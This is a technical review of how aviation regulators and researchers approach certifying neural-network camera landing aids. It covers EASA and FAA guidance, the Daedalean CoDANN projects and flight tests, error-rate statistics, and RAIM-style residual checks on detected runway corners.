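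EASA points out that even that figure is an average over all inputs. ICAO's integrity requirement applies "in any approach", so a network that is excellent at noon and poor at dusk could have an acceptable average and still fail the requirement. EASA suggests finding the parts of the ODD where errors are concentrated, then limiting the system's use there or changing its design. It also acknowledges that connecting machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

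None of the monitoring objectives sets the share of bad outputs a monitor must catch, or the share of good ones it may reject. SA-03 leaves thresholds to the applicant, but these are for checking the design's assumptions in service, not alert limits. EASA also does not prescribe the tools for the work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) tries to fill that gap. The closest the objectives come to addressing false alarms is a suggestion under SRM-02 that pilots could switch the function off if its erroneous outputs distract them. That would suit a display, but would not help an autopilot that has just lost its only guidance.

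This flexibility exists because a runway display and an automatic landing system need very different monitors, and a single detection rate would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But two applicants with similar systems could negotiate different detection rates, and neither can know beforehand what EASA will accept.

### Recording in service and falling back

EASA wants recordings so that the operator can manage the safety of its flights, the manufacturer can check that the design's assumptions still hold, and accident investigators can reconstruct what happened. The recordings should contain enough data to rebuild the sequence of inputs and outputs when the system departs from its expected behaviour. Data for accident investigation should be stored in crashworthy memory.

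For a camera, the inputs are images. An uncompressed colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels is about 3 megabytes, so ten images a second over a 150-second approach add up to almost 5 gigabytes. Compression would reduce this, but it could remove the faint detail that misled the network.

Service data can reveal a change in the network's performance far sooner than a weakness in the monitor. If a fleet flies 100,000 approaches a year and the network produces a dangerous fault in 1 of every 1,000, the fleet will see about 100 faults a year, enough to notice if the rate doubles. If the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of those faults, the fleet will see an average of one miss per century. Recordings can show that the weather or the runways differ from what the designers assumed, but they cannot confirm such a low miss rate within the life of the aircraft.

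The SRM objectives apply when the developer cannot fully explain the network or provide complete evidence about its training. EASA then suggests monitoring the output, *passivating* the system (stopping outputs that could do harm) and recovering through "a traditional backup system". The monitor may need to be independent of the network. These measures cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment, because EASA accepts them only as compensation for gaps in explainability and learning assurance.

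### The W-shaped development process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They break the system's requirements into smaller ones on the way down, write the code at the bottom, and test each level against its requirements on the way up. A network needs extra steps because its behaviour comes from data, and adding them turns the V into a W. The developer first writes requirements for the learned component and defines its ODD, then collects images that cover the ODD and checks them. The developer trains the network, tests it on images kept out of the training set, and converts it to run on the aircraft's computer. The converted network is then tested again, first by itself and then as part of the whole system, because conversion can change the outputs slightly, for example by storing the network's values with fewer digits, and even a one-pixel error is serious at long range.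 A monitor that is itself a trained network would need to go through the same steps.

### From guidance to European rules

EASA began turning its guidance into rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it covers Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven systems, with sections on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The concept paper deals with ODD, output and confidence monitoring under AI assurance, so the proposal's AI assurance section is the most likely to affect a landing monitor.

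The proposal is not yet binding. AVweb reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, originally planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. This second proposal matters more to a landing system because it could connect the general objectives to the rules for aircraft design. An EASA document on the rulemaking lists "all related Certification Specifications" among the texts to be amended, which could include CS-AWO, where the touchdown limits for automatic landing are set.

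EASA is also extending the concept paper. It released a draft, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, which includes operations in which the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The guidance would therefore, for the first time, cover the cargo aircraft that lands itself, but EASA would still need to relax its limit on criticality to accept a landing function at level A.

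In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) stresses that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect drifting data and unexpected behaviour. For a landing system, the first question applies to any claim that a pilot will catch what the monitor misses.

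### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a strategy without detailed certification requirements, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. In that paper, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aerospace companies, compare the American and European approaches. The FAA prefers to use existing safety processes and to add new methods only where those clearly fall short. Initial approvals will cover only "learned" systems, whose networks stay fixed in service, and not "learning" systems, which keep changing. The agency wants to begin with less critical functions, such as advisory tools at level D, and sees cargo operations and experimental aircraft as good places to gain experience.

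The FAA handles new certification questions through *issue papers*, in which it and the applicant record the question and agree how to resolve it for that project. An applicant with a camera landing system could propose a monitor, a miss rate and a test plan, and the FAA could accept or change them. This lets the agency learn from real designs before it writes general rules. But an agreement for one project gives the next applicant little certainty, and Bezzecchi and colleagues want the authorities to publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI.

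In meetings with industry, the FAA has also listed six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence:

| Characteristic | What it could mean for a runway network |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the marked corners match the labelled ones |
| Behaviour | What the network does inside its ODD, and what it does outside |
| Expected error | How far off the corners are likely to be on new images |
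| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good an output is |
| Sensitivity | How far a corner moves when the image changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the images cover all valid inputs |

The list does not include a monitor, but some of the evidence would be hard to supply without one. The FAA counts whatever a network does outside its ODD as unintended behaviour. A runway network will usually still output corner estimates in fog, so the applicant has to show that something stops them from reaching the autopilot. The existing rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is another reason to include a monitor.

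In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described EASA and the FAA as developing guidance that would adapt established safety principles to machine learning. Until the FAA finishes its general guidance, the issue paper remains the practical route.

### The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324

Aviation authorities often leave technical methods to industry standards. The FAA and EASA, for example, accept the same standard for airborne software. A new standard from a joint committee of SAE (G-34) and EUROCAE (WG-114) could play the same role for machine learning. This document, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, would be voluntary, but an authority could accept it as a way to show compliance.

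Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the committee had scheduled the first release for mid-2026. The planned release covers only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues still call the standard "forthcoming" in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), but this is weak evidence of a delay because the word appears in a passage about earlier research.

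The draft follows a W-shaped process similar to EASA's. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its steps for managing data, designing and verifying the model, and checking that the model still performs correctly on the aircraft's hardware. They mention no required detection or false-alarm rate. Decisions about monitors would mostly be made in the system's safety assessment, which the standard leaves largely unchanged apart from added considerations specific to machine learning.

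*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), an earlier paper connected with the committee's work, shows how such a decision might arise. It sorts data by its relation to the ODD. The developer then uses the categories to work out how each kind of input could affect the larger system, and what training evidence or design features would limit the harm. For a runway camera, the developer might add training images for rare but valid views of the runway and a monitor for images from outside the ODD.

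EASA needs the draft in time for RMT.0742 and wants it to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft. The FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the network installed in the aircraft. This disagreement is about what evidence to rely on. Nobody can test a network on every possible image, so some of the confidence in it has to come from careful development, but a carefully developed network can still confuse parallel runways. The FAA's emphasis is attractive for a monitor because the miss rate in the integrity budget is a property of the finished system and has to be demonstrated on that system.

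The table compares what the three approaches ask for.

| | EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | FAA roadmap and issue papers | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standing | Guidance, which EASA can make binding for a project | A strategy, plus agreements for individual projects | Voluntary standard, which authorities may recognise |
| Is a monitor required? | Expected for inputs, outputs and confidence | No general requirement in the roadmap's principles | Depends on the system's safety assessment |
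| Is a detection or false-alarm rate given? | Not in the monitoring objectives | Not in the principles or the six characteristics | Not in Bezzecchi and colleagues' account |
| Who sets the rate? | The applicant, subject to EASA's approval | The applicant and the FAA, for each project | The applicant, through the safety assessment |
| Criticality of the learned component | Up to level C at first | Starts with functions such as those at level D | Levels C and D in the first release |

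### What the authorities have approved

The clearest American precedent is a tool from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how the company could show compliance. This approval does not in itself allow the tool to be installed. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

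Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and process, and test results. A developer could document a runway network under the same headings, but the evidence would be much harder to produce. The Collins network replaces an existing algorithm, so engineers can run that algorithm to get the correct output for any input. To get the correct output for a runway image, they need to know where the aircraft was when the camera took the image.

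In Europe, several manufacturers had applied to certify learned functions, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft could be certified early in 2026. Under the concept paper, the applicant would then be responsible for a continuous safety assessment once the system was in service. Soudain's forecast does not establish that EASA issued the certificate. The agency's September 2026 overview of its AI work names no certified product, but it deals mainly with guidance, rules and research, so EASA may still have issued one.

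Research demonstrations have gone somewhat further than the Collins tool, though they are not approvals. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that learned functions, including a network that reads runway signs, can fit existing assurance methods up to level C.

Their own design, for collision avoidance, aims higher. It pairs a neural network, which is right in at least 97% of cases, with a table that stores the correct answer for every input the network gets wrong, so the combined system is right at every point they checked. They could check every point because the system takes only a handful of numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and they already had the right answer for each combination. But a runway camera's images have far too many possible values to list, and a monitor has to judge an output without knowing the correct one.

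## What did regulators learn from examining a neural-network landing system?

Between 2019 and 2021, EASA and the FAA each worked with the Swiss company Daedalean to find out how an authority could certify a neural network. The work led to three public reports. The two written with EASA set out how to get from a network's average error to a failure rate for a whole system. The third, written for the FAA, applied this approach to a landing system that flew in Florida. The regulators gained a development process and a clear account of what an applicant has to prove. The projects didn't establish the integrity risk of a landing system, and the flights exposed errors that last for many images, which are the hardest kind to account for when deriving a failure rate from average error.

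EASA and Daedalean published the first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), in March 2020, with the landing system as its example. CoDANN II followed in May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft. Daedalean's engineers wrote the FAA's November 2021 report on runway guidance for landing. It carries a notice that it is not FAA policy, so its favourable conclusions are the developer's.

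### A landing aid for clear days

The system's camera takes six images a second. One network finds the runways in each image, and conventional software tracks them from one image to the next. Once the pilot selects a runway or the flight plan specifies one, the software crops the image to that runway and passes it to a second network, the runway extractor. This network estimates six numbers that describe the runway's outline, including the position of the vanishing point, where the two long edges would meet if they continued to the horizon. A formula turns the six numbers into a pose, and a Kalman filter smooths the result.

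Daedalean's engineers avoided relying on the four corners because trees can hide them and a small error in one corner can badly distort the estimated height. But their method gives only six numbers, just enough to determine a pose, so, as with three visible corners, no mismatch is left over to reveal a mistake. The system takes the runway's width from a database because a single camera cannot distinguish a small runway nearby from a large one further away.

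The engineers designed the system for small aircraft in daylight and good weather, with visibility of at least 4 km and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon. It was meant to guide the aircraft from 2 nautical miles to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 m) from the runway. Another system would have had to complete the landing, so the word "Autoland" in the report's title is misleading.

The engineers assessed two uses of the guidance. In the first, a pilot sees it on a display. In the second, an autopilot follows it with no human involved. The table shows how they classified the main failures.

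| Failure | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, with an alert | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, without an alert | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong guidance, without an alert | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring gives spurious alerts | Minor | Minor |

The regulators assigned guidance and monitoring the same development assurance level, which was C for a system that only gives advice and A for one that lands the aircraft autonomously. They also concluded that an autonomous system needs an independent monitor that checks the guidance against other sensors. They classified spurious alerts as minor only because they assumed that the aircraft has another way to land, which would not be true if the camera were the last working landing aid.

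One questionable assignment is that the function that finds the runway gets only level D, even for autonomous landing. The engineers' own fault tree for the advisory system lists locking on to the wrong runway as a cause of wrong guidance. Wrong guidance is a major failure in that system and a catastrophic one without a pilot.

### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing made two flights along Florida's Atlantic coast while FAA staff observed. It flew 18 test approaches in total and landed at Melbourne at the end of each flight.

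| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4, around midday | Good guidance, with the runway lost for a few seconds during sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4, around midday | Good guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3, late in the day | Good guidance despite glare, but distance and height slightly too low |
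| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7, towards and after sunset | The system engaged later as the light faded, but always more than 1 nautical mile out |

On the two failed approaches at Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. Its uncertainty estimate was very high, so it gave no guidance, which is the safe response. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. The interruptions during sharp turns occurred because the prototype's slow computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds.

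In the evening, the FAA's pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect. The camera had a fixed aperture and a short exposure, so its images were darker than the pilots' view. On the final landing at Melbourne, in light well below the design limits, the system did not engage.

The low readings at Vero Beach 12R came from a slightly wrong runway width in the database. If a database gives 30 m for a runway that is 32 m wide, every calculated distance and height is 6% too low. The angle of descent still looks right because distance and height are too low by the same proportion, and the error can't be detected from the six numbers.

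The flights could not establish how accurate the guidance was by the standards of a precision approach. On the first approach, the guidance mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track. Using the system's method of measuring glide slope, that is about 15 m of height at 1 nautical mile from the runway and 8 m where the guidance ends. But the engineers assumed that the GPS track could be off by 10 m, which equals the strictest vertical alert limit for satellite guidance. They had also switched off the detector for out-of-distribution inputs because it was unfinished, so the 18 approaches tested the network and its filter without a main part of the monitoring.

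### Familiar and unfamiliar runways

The engineers trained and checked the runway extractor on more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports, plus 30,000 synthetic ones. A person had to mark the runway in each real image, which took about 20 seconds per image and about 1,100 hours in all.

The table gives results for one of the six numbers, the distance in the image from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway. The last column checks the network's uncertainty estimates. If the errors follow a bell curve and the network estimates their spread correctly, about 68% should fall within one estimated standard deviation.

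| Images held back from training | Median error, pixels | Error exceeded by 5% of images, pixels | Errors within one stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training flights | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Whole approaches at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Whole approaches at Valkaria, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Whole approaches at Brno, Czech Republic | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
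| Runways absent from the training data | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

On unfamiliar runways, the median error was about ten times as large as on random images from the training flights, and the network's stated uncertainty didn't rise enough to match. A share of 27% is what a bell curve would give if the true spread were about three times the stated one. A Kalman filter would therefore give the network's estimates about eight times too much weight. The figures come from a snapshot after 275 rounds of training, so the version that flew may have been better. But the engineers' later analysis found the same weakness, and they concluded that the network had memorised some features of its training runways.

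They also blurred parts of the images to find out what the network relied on. In almost all cases, blurring the runway increased the error much more than blurring the background. Blurring a small square had the most effect when the square was on the runway's lines or corners or on the horizon. These results suggest that the network relies on the right features, but they don't show that it interprets those features correctly.

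The largest gap in the evidence was the lack of a test set. The process calls for a final check on images not used in development, but the project didn't have the time or money to prepare them. The engineers instead used the validation images, which they had already used to compare versions of the network. They also acknowledged that they needed more images of bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 m.

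### From average error to failures per frame

The landing system's developers had average errors, but a safety assessment needs a probability of failure. The CoDANN argument connects them in stages, and its starting point is a *generalisation bound*, a statistical limit on the generalisation gap that EASA now asks applicants to allow for. In the form that the FAA report gives:

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

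E_in is the average error on the developer's images, and E_out is the average error on all the images the system could receive within its operating conditions. The margin ε is the limit on the gap between the two. δ is the chance that the developer collected an unrepresentative set of images. It describes how far to trust the evidence and isn't a failure rate in flight.

The bound holds only if the images are independent samples from the conditions of use. A simple version, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how much this matters. If a finished network either passes or fails on each of n new images, then

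ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 200,000 independent images and δ = 1%, the margin is 0.3 percentage points. But consecutive images from one approach are nearly identical. At six images a second for 90 seconds, 200,000 images cover about 370 approaches. If all the images in an approach pass or fail together, n is 370 and the margin grows to 8 points. For performance at a new airport, the relevant sample may be the 14 airports, and the margin is then 41 points, too wide to be useful. Other formulas give tighter margins for rare failures, but even a perfect score on 200,000 independent images would show, with 99% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 2 in 100,000.

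The next stage turns a limit on the average error into a limit on dangerous errors in a single image, or frame. Suppose the sideways error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2 m, and an error above 20 m is dangerous. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any shape of distribution, at most (2/20)² = 1% of frames can be dangerous. If the errors follow a bell curve, the fraction is about 10⁻²³, which is 21 orders of magnitude smaller.

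Daedalean's network assumes a bell curve for each image, with a spread that varies between images, but its measured errors give reason for caution about that assumption. Under a single bell curve, the error exceeded by 5% of images is 2.9 times the median. In the table's first row it is 11 times the median, and on the unfamiliar runways 18 times. Mixing near and distant runways explains part of this, since distant ones are harder to measure. But an applicant who wants to use the smaller figure would have to show that the extreme errors, of which there are few examples, also follow the curve.

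### From frames to the whole system

A failure rate of 1% per frame would be far too high if the autopilot followed each frame separately. The tracker and filter combine many frames, so one bad estimate has little effect, though how much they help depends on how long errors last. CoDANN uses them, together with runtime monitoring, to derive the system's failure rate from the network's.

For example, suppose the filter goes dangerously wrong only if all 12 frames in a two-second period are wrong. A 90-second approach contains 45 such periods. The figures below are illustrative and keep the error rate of 1% per frame.

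| How long an error lasts | Independent chances to be right in two seconds | Chance that a given two-second period is all wrong | Chance per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 12 | 10⁻²⁴ | About 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Half a second | 4 | 10⁻⁸ | About 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One second | 2 | 10⁻⁴ | About 5 × 10⁻³ |
| The whole approach | 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |

The result is close to the satellite requirement of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach if errors last half a second, but 10,000 times worse if they last a second. The FAA report therefore analyzes the *autocorrelation time* of the network's errors, the time they take to become effectively independent.

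The average duration of errors can be short even when the most dangerous ones persist. Suppose nearly all errors vanish within one frame, but in 1 of 1,000 approaches some condition causes errors throughout. The average is still short, but the system fails in that one approach, however good its filter is. The Florida flights produced a lasting error because the wrong width in the database affected every frame of an approach in the same way. Low sun, a parallel runway or an unfamiliar runway surface could have a similar effect.

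Lasting errors can also make a filter overconfident. A standard Kalman filter treats the errors in successive measurements as independent. If it averages 12 frames that all contain the same error, its uncertainty estimate can shrink by a factor of 3.5 while the actual error stays the same. On the first Florida approach, the filter's uncertainty estimate was much smaller than the network's, which is an improvement only to the extent that the network's errors were independent.

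### What CoDANN II added

The generalisation bound says nothing about images from outside the operating conditions, so the system's total risk has a second part:

P(system failure) ≤ P(failure inside the conditions) + P(outside them and undetected)

Any performance guarantee requires checking the input distribution during flight, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2021). Developers can describe the distribution with explicit limits on conditions such as weather and brightness, or have an algorithm learn it from unlabelled images. A learned description can capture features that nobody thought to list, but it is harder to interpret.

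Daedalean planned both kinds of check for the landing system. Ordinary software would verify that the aircraft was in the right area and that the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness were within set limits. The other check used four copies of the runway extractor, identical in design but trained from different random starting values. The system would flag an image if the combined uncertainty, including any disagreement between the copies, exceeded a threshold taken from the training images.

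This second check has two weaknesses. A familiar but distant runway can trigger it, because distance also raises the uncertainty. More seriously, the four copies learned from the same images, which makes the correlated errors EASA warns about more likely. The low uncertainty reported on unfamiliar runways suggests that this risk was real.

CoDANN II treats the network like any other sensor, whose measurements come with a stated uncertainty that the developer must check against actual errors. The 68% test is one such check. It needs to be repeated for each kind of runway and condition, because a pooled result could look acceptable even if the network were overconfident at every new airport. A good result would also be little evidence about the rare, large errors that matter most for integrity.

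Cima and colleagues use the system's architecture to determine the assurance level. The developer identifies the hazards that the network contributes to, then assigns assurance levels to the network and the other components. Giving the network in the Daedalean landing system a lower level would have shifted much of the assurance burden to a monitor that was still unfinished when the aircraft flew.

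CoDANN II uses the detection of other aircraft as its example, and much of it applies to the first stage of a landing system. Daedalean's runway detector has the same structure, a network that draws boxes around objects and a tracker that follows them, so the analysis of missed and false detections applies to it too. The example has nothing equivalent to the runway extractor. A traffic detector mainly has to detect aircraft, but a landing system can find the runway correctly and still calculate a dangerous position from it.

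### What became of the system

The projects influenced the rules more than they advanced the product. The first CoDANN report introduced the W-shaped process, which EASA then adopted in its guidance. The guidance also includes the landing system as a worked example.

Approval took longer. In December 2021, Daedalean applied for a supplemental type certificate, an approval to modify an existing aircraft type, for traffic detection, not landing. By April 2022, the FAA had written an issue paper and EASA had written its equivalent. Daedalean published a plan to certify traffic detection and landing advice at level C in 2023, followed by an emergency automatic landing function at level B in 2024. The FAA report had put autonomous landing guidance at level A, and EASA's later limit of level C would have excluded the emergency function anyway.

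In August 2025, Destinus, a European drone developer, agreed to buy Daedalean. Alcock's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* reports a price of about $225 million and names three Destinus uncrewed aircraft that could use the technology. ASDNews' *Destinus completes acquisition of Daedalean* (2025) lists military uses including navigation without satellites and target-seeking sensors for interceptors. Destinus promised to continue Daedalean's civil work, including pilot assistance.

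No authority appears to have announced approval of the landing system. When the sale closed, Aerospace Testing International's *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (2026) still described Daedalean's software as "certifiable". The certificate that EASA's AI programme manager expected in early 2026 was for traffic detection, not landing.

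## How can the known shape of the runway expose a wrong position estimate?

A runway is a rectangle of known size, so only some arrangements of four corners in an image can be views of it. If the network marks four corners that fit no possible view, at least one of them is wrong, and software can detect this without knowing where the aircraft is. Satellite receivers have long checked their signals by similar reasoning. Researchers at Stanford University and Airbus have adapted the method to runway corners, first to reject bad images and then to calculate a protection level. In simulation, the protection level 2 km from the runway is only a few metres sideways and in height if another sensor supplies the aircraft's orientation. The check misses errors that preserve the runway's shape, which can include mistaking one parallel runway for another.

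### How a satellite receiver checks itself

A satellite receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing a signal. It has four unknowns, three for its position and one for the error of its own clock, so it needs four satellites. A fifth provides a spare measurement, which lets the receiver test whether all five agree on a single position. This test is called *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM). Receivers need it because ground controllers can take up to two hours to correct a satellite that is sending false data.

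As a simpler example, suppose three instruments measure a height of 100 m as 100 m, 100 m and 130 m. The average is 110 m, and the differences from it, called *residuals*, are −10 m, −10 m and +20 m. If the instruments are normally accurate to a metre, residuals this large reveal a fault, but the fault has still raised the average by 10 m. If all three instruments had read 30 m too high, the average would be 30 m wrong and the residuals would be zero.

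Detecting a fault takes less redundancy than locating it. If the only two instruments read 100 m and 130 m, one must be wrong, but nothing shows which. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains that five satellites may reveal a large position error, while identifying the faulty satellite takes at least six. Detection and identification also depend on where the satellites are in the sky. An altimeter can replace one satellite in either case, according to a 2009 FAA briefing.

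A receiver that identifies the faulty satellite can drop it and keep navigating. Joerger and Pervan point out in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* that this reduces the continuity risk but increases the integrity risk. The integrity risk increases partly because the receiver may drop the wrong satellite.

RAIM also calculates protection levels. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019), an earlier attempt to apply RAIM to drone cameras, describes them as the largest horizontal and vertical errors that the fault test is not expected to detect. Early RAIM methods assumed at most one faulty satellite. A newer version, Advanced RAIM, assigns a probability to each possible fault and can allow for several at once. *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description* (Blanch, Walter and colleagues, 2012) presents it as a way to provide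 vertical guidance worldwide with less ground equipment. The work on runway corners accounts for faults in the same way as Advanced RAIM.

### Corners in place of satellites

Each runway corner provides two measurements, its horizontal and vertical position in the image. The number of spare measurements depends on how many unknowns the solver has to estimate.

| | Satellite receiver | Camera, full pose | Camera, orientation supplied |
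|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Measurements | 5, from five satellites | 8, from four corners | 8, from four corners |
| Spare measurements | 1 | 2 | 5 |

When the aircraft's orientation is unknown, the four runway corners give eight measurements for six unknowns. The two spare measurements are enough to detect a fault but not to identify which corner is wrong. Removing any one corner leaves six measurements for six unknowns, so a pose can fit the remaining corners exactly even if they are wrong. The software therefore has to discard the whole image. If one corner is hidden to begin with, the residuals are always zero and the check always passes, so the system has to treat it as unavailable.

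The test also requires an estimate of how accurately each corner has been located, because a three-pixel mismatch that would be alarming for a sharp corner is normal for one far away in haze. Valentin and colleagues' 2025 network therefore estimates an uncertainty for each corner. It produces a coarse heat map for the corner and takes the average position, weighted by the heat, which can locate the corner more finely than the cells of the map. A separate output gives the standard deviations of the horizontal and vertical errors.

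Nobody has to label the training images with uncertainties. For an error e and a stated standard deviation σ, the penalty during training is, in its simplest form,

e² / 2σ² + ln σ.

The first term is large when the network outputs a small σ and makes a large error, and the second term grows if the network outputs a large σ every time. The penalty is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error on images of that kind.

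### The residual test

The solver fits a pose to the four corners, and the software calculates where the corners would appear from that pose. It divides each residual r by its stated standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up:

s = Σᵢ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

If the errors follow bell curves of the stated widths, s follows a *chi-square distribution*, whose shape depends only on the number of spare measurements, called the *degrees of freedom*. With two degrees of freedom, s averages 2, and the chance that noise alone produces a value above x is e^(−x/2). To limit false alarms to 1 in 100,000, the software rejects the image when s exceeds −2 ln(10⁻⁵), which is about 23.

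The algorithm printed in the 2025 paper reverses this test. It calculates the *density* of the chi-square distribution at s, the height of the curve at that point, and rejects the image if the density is above the threshold. But the density is highest when the corners fit well. The paper's text describes the correct test, in which a large s triggers the alert, so the error is probably in the printed algorithm and not in the experiments.

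| s | Density | Chance of a value this high from noise alone | Correct decision at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.61 | Accept |
| 10 | 0.0034 | 0.0067 | Accept |
| 30 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Reject |

With a density threshold of 0.01, the printed rule would reject the best fit in the table and accept the other two. Reversing the inequality would only partly fix this, because with five degrees of freedom the density is close to zero for both nearly perfect and terrible fits, and the software would reject both. Bruvik and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, avoid both problems by using the probability in the tail of the distribution instead. Both papers take their mathematics from *Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM* (Joerger, Chan and Pervan, 2014), which derives the test step by step for satellite navigation.

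### How the test performed on runway images

Valentin and colleagues trained three versions of their network on 10,093 images from LARD, a public dataset of landing approaches, and tested them on another 1,261. Their average errors ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for versions with a more conventional output layer. All three ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop, so a landing system could run the network on every frame.

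These errors apply to crops of 224 by 224 pixels that always contained the whole runway. If the runway was too large for the crop, the researchers halved the image's resolution until the runway fitted, so one pixel in the crop can represent several in the original. The results therefore exclude mistakes in finding the runway and understate errors at close range.

The researchers then checked whether the network's uncertainties were *calibrated*, meaning that errors stay within the predicted range as often as they should. The uncertainties also have to be *sharp*, or as small as the evidence allows, because a network could assign the same large uncertainty to every image and still be calibrated on average. The network did well on both measures, with a typical standard deviation of about one pixel, though it was slightly overconfident. Valentin and colleagues suggest widening every standard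 deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use.

The false-alarm rate is sensitive to errors in the stated spread because the threshold lies far in the tail of the distribution. If the true spread is 1.2 times the stated one, s is on average 1.44 times as large as it should be, and the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 23 rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000.

The calibration result is also close to a best case, because the validation images were a random sample from the same pool as the training images. On unfamiliar runways, for instance, Daedalean's network understated its uncertainty by a factor of about three. If the same happened to a network checked by this test, about 28% of images with only ordinary errors would exceed the threshold. A widespread loss of calibration would at least be noticeable, because it would trigger many alerts.

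To test the monitor, Valentin and colleagues calculated s for every validation image. The values closely matched the chi-square curve, as they should if nothing is wrong. The team then recalculated s as though the network had misplaced the far end of each runway by 184 m, the mistake they had seen it make. The new values were clearly separated from the normal ones, so a threshold between them would catch this fault.

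The experiment tests one type of fault at one size, and the paper reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Its 1,261 images would have been too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. A safety assessment also has the harder task of determining how large an error could go undetected.

### From a passed test to a protection level

A fault can pass the test because it leaves only small residuals, or because noise happens to cancel them. Bruvik and colleagues calculate how wrong the position could be despite a pass. For each direction j (sideways, height or distance along the approach), the protection level is

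PLⱼ = gⱼ × λ + k × σⱼ.

The first term allows for an undetected fault and the second for ordinary noise. The slope gⱼ is how many metres a fault shifts the position for each standard deviation of residual it leaves. λ is the size, measured by its residual, of the largest fault that the test could miss with more than the allowed probability. σⱼ is the standard deviation of the position error due to noise, and k is a multiplier large enough to make noise errors beyond kσⱼ acceptably rare.

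To find the slope, the software treats the camera's geometry as linear near the estimated pose. A matrix H describes how far each corner coordinate moves, in standard deviations, when the pose changes slightly. Its pseudo-inverse H⁺ does the reverse and gives the change in pose that best fits a set of corner movements. If f is the fault in the corners, the solver absorbs H⁺f into the pose and leaves f − HH⁺f as the residual. The slope is therefore

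gⱼ = |(H⁺f)ⱼ| / ‖f − HH⁺f‖.

Nobody knows in advance which way a faulty corner will move, so the software assumes the direction that causes the most position error for the least residual. It calculates this direction from a formula, without searching. It repeats the calculation for each corner and keeps the worst result.

### The four-corner case, worked through

In their simulation, Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner is faulty with a probability of 10⁻⁴, independently of the others. They allow a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵ and an integrity risk of 10⁻⁵, which they split equally between faults and noise. The results below are for four corners and an unknown orientation.

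| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 8 measurements − 6 unknowns | 2 |
| Threshold for s | −2 ln(10⁻⁵) | About 23, or 4.8² |
| Probability that one corner is faulty | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Integrity risk set aside for faults | 10⁻⁵ / 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
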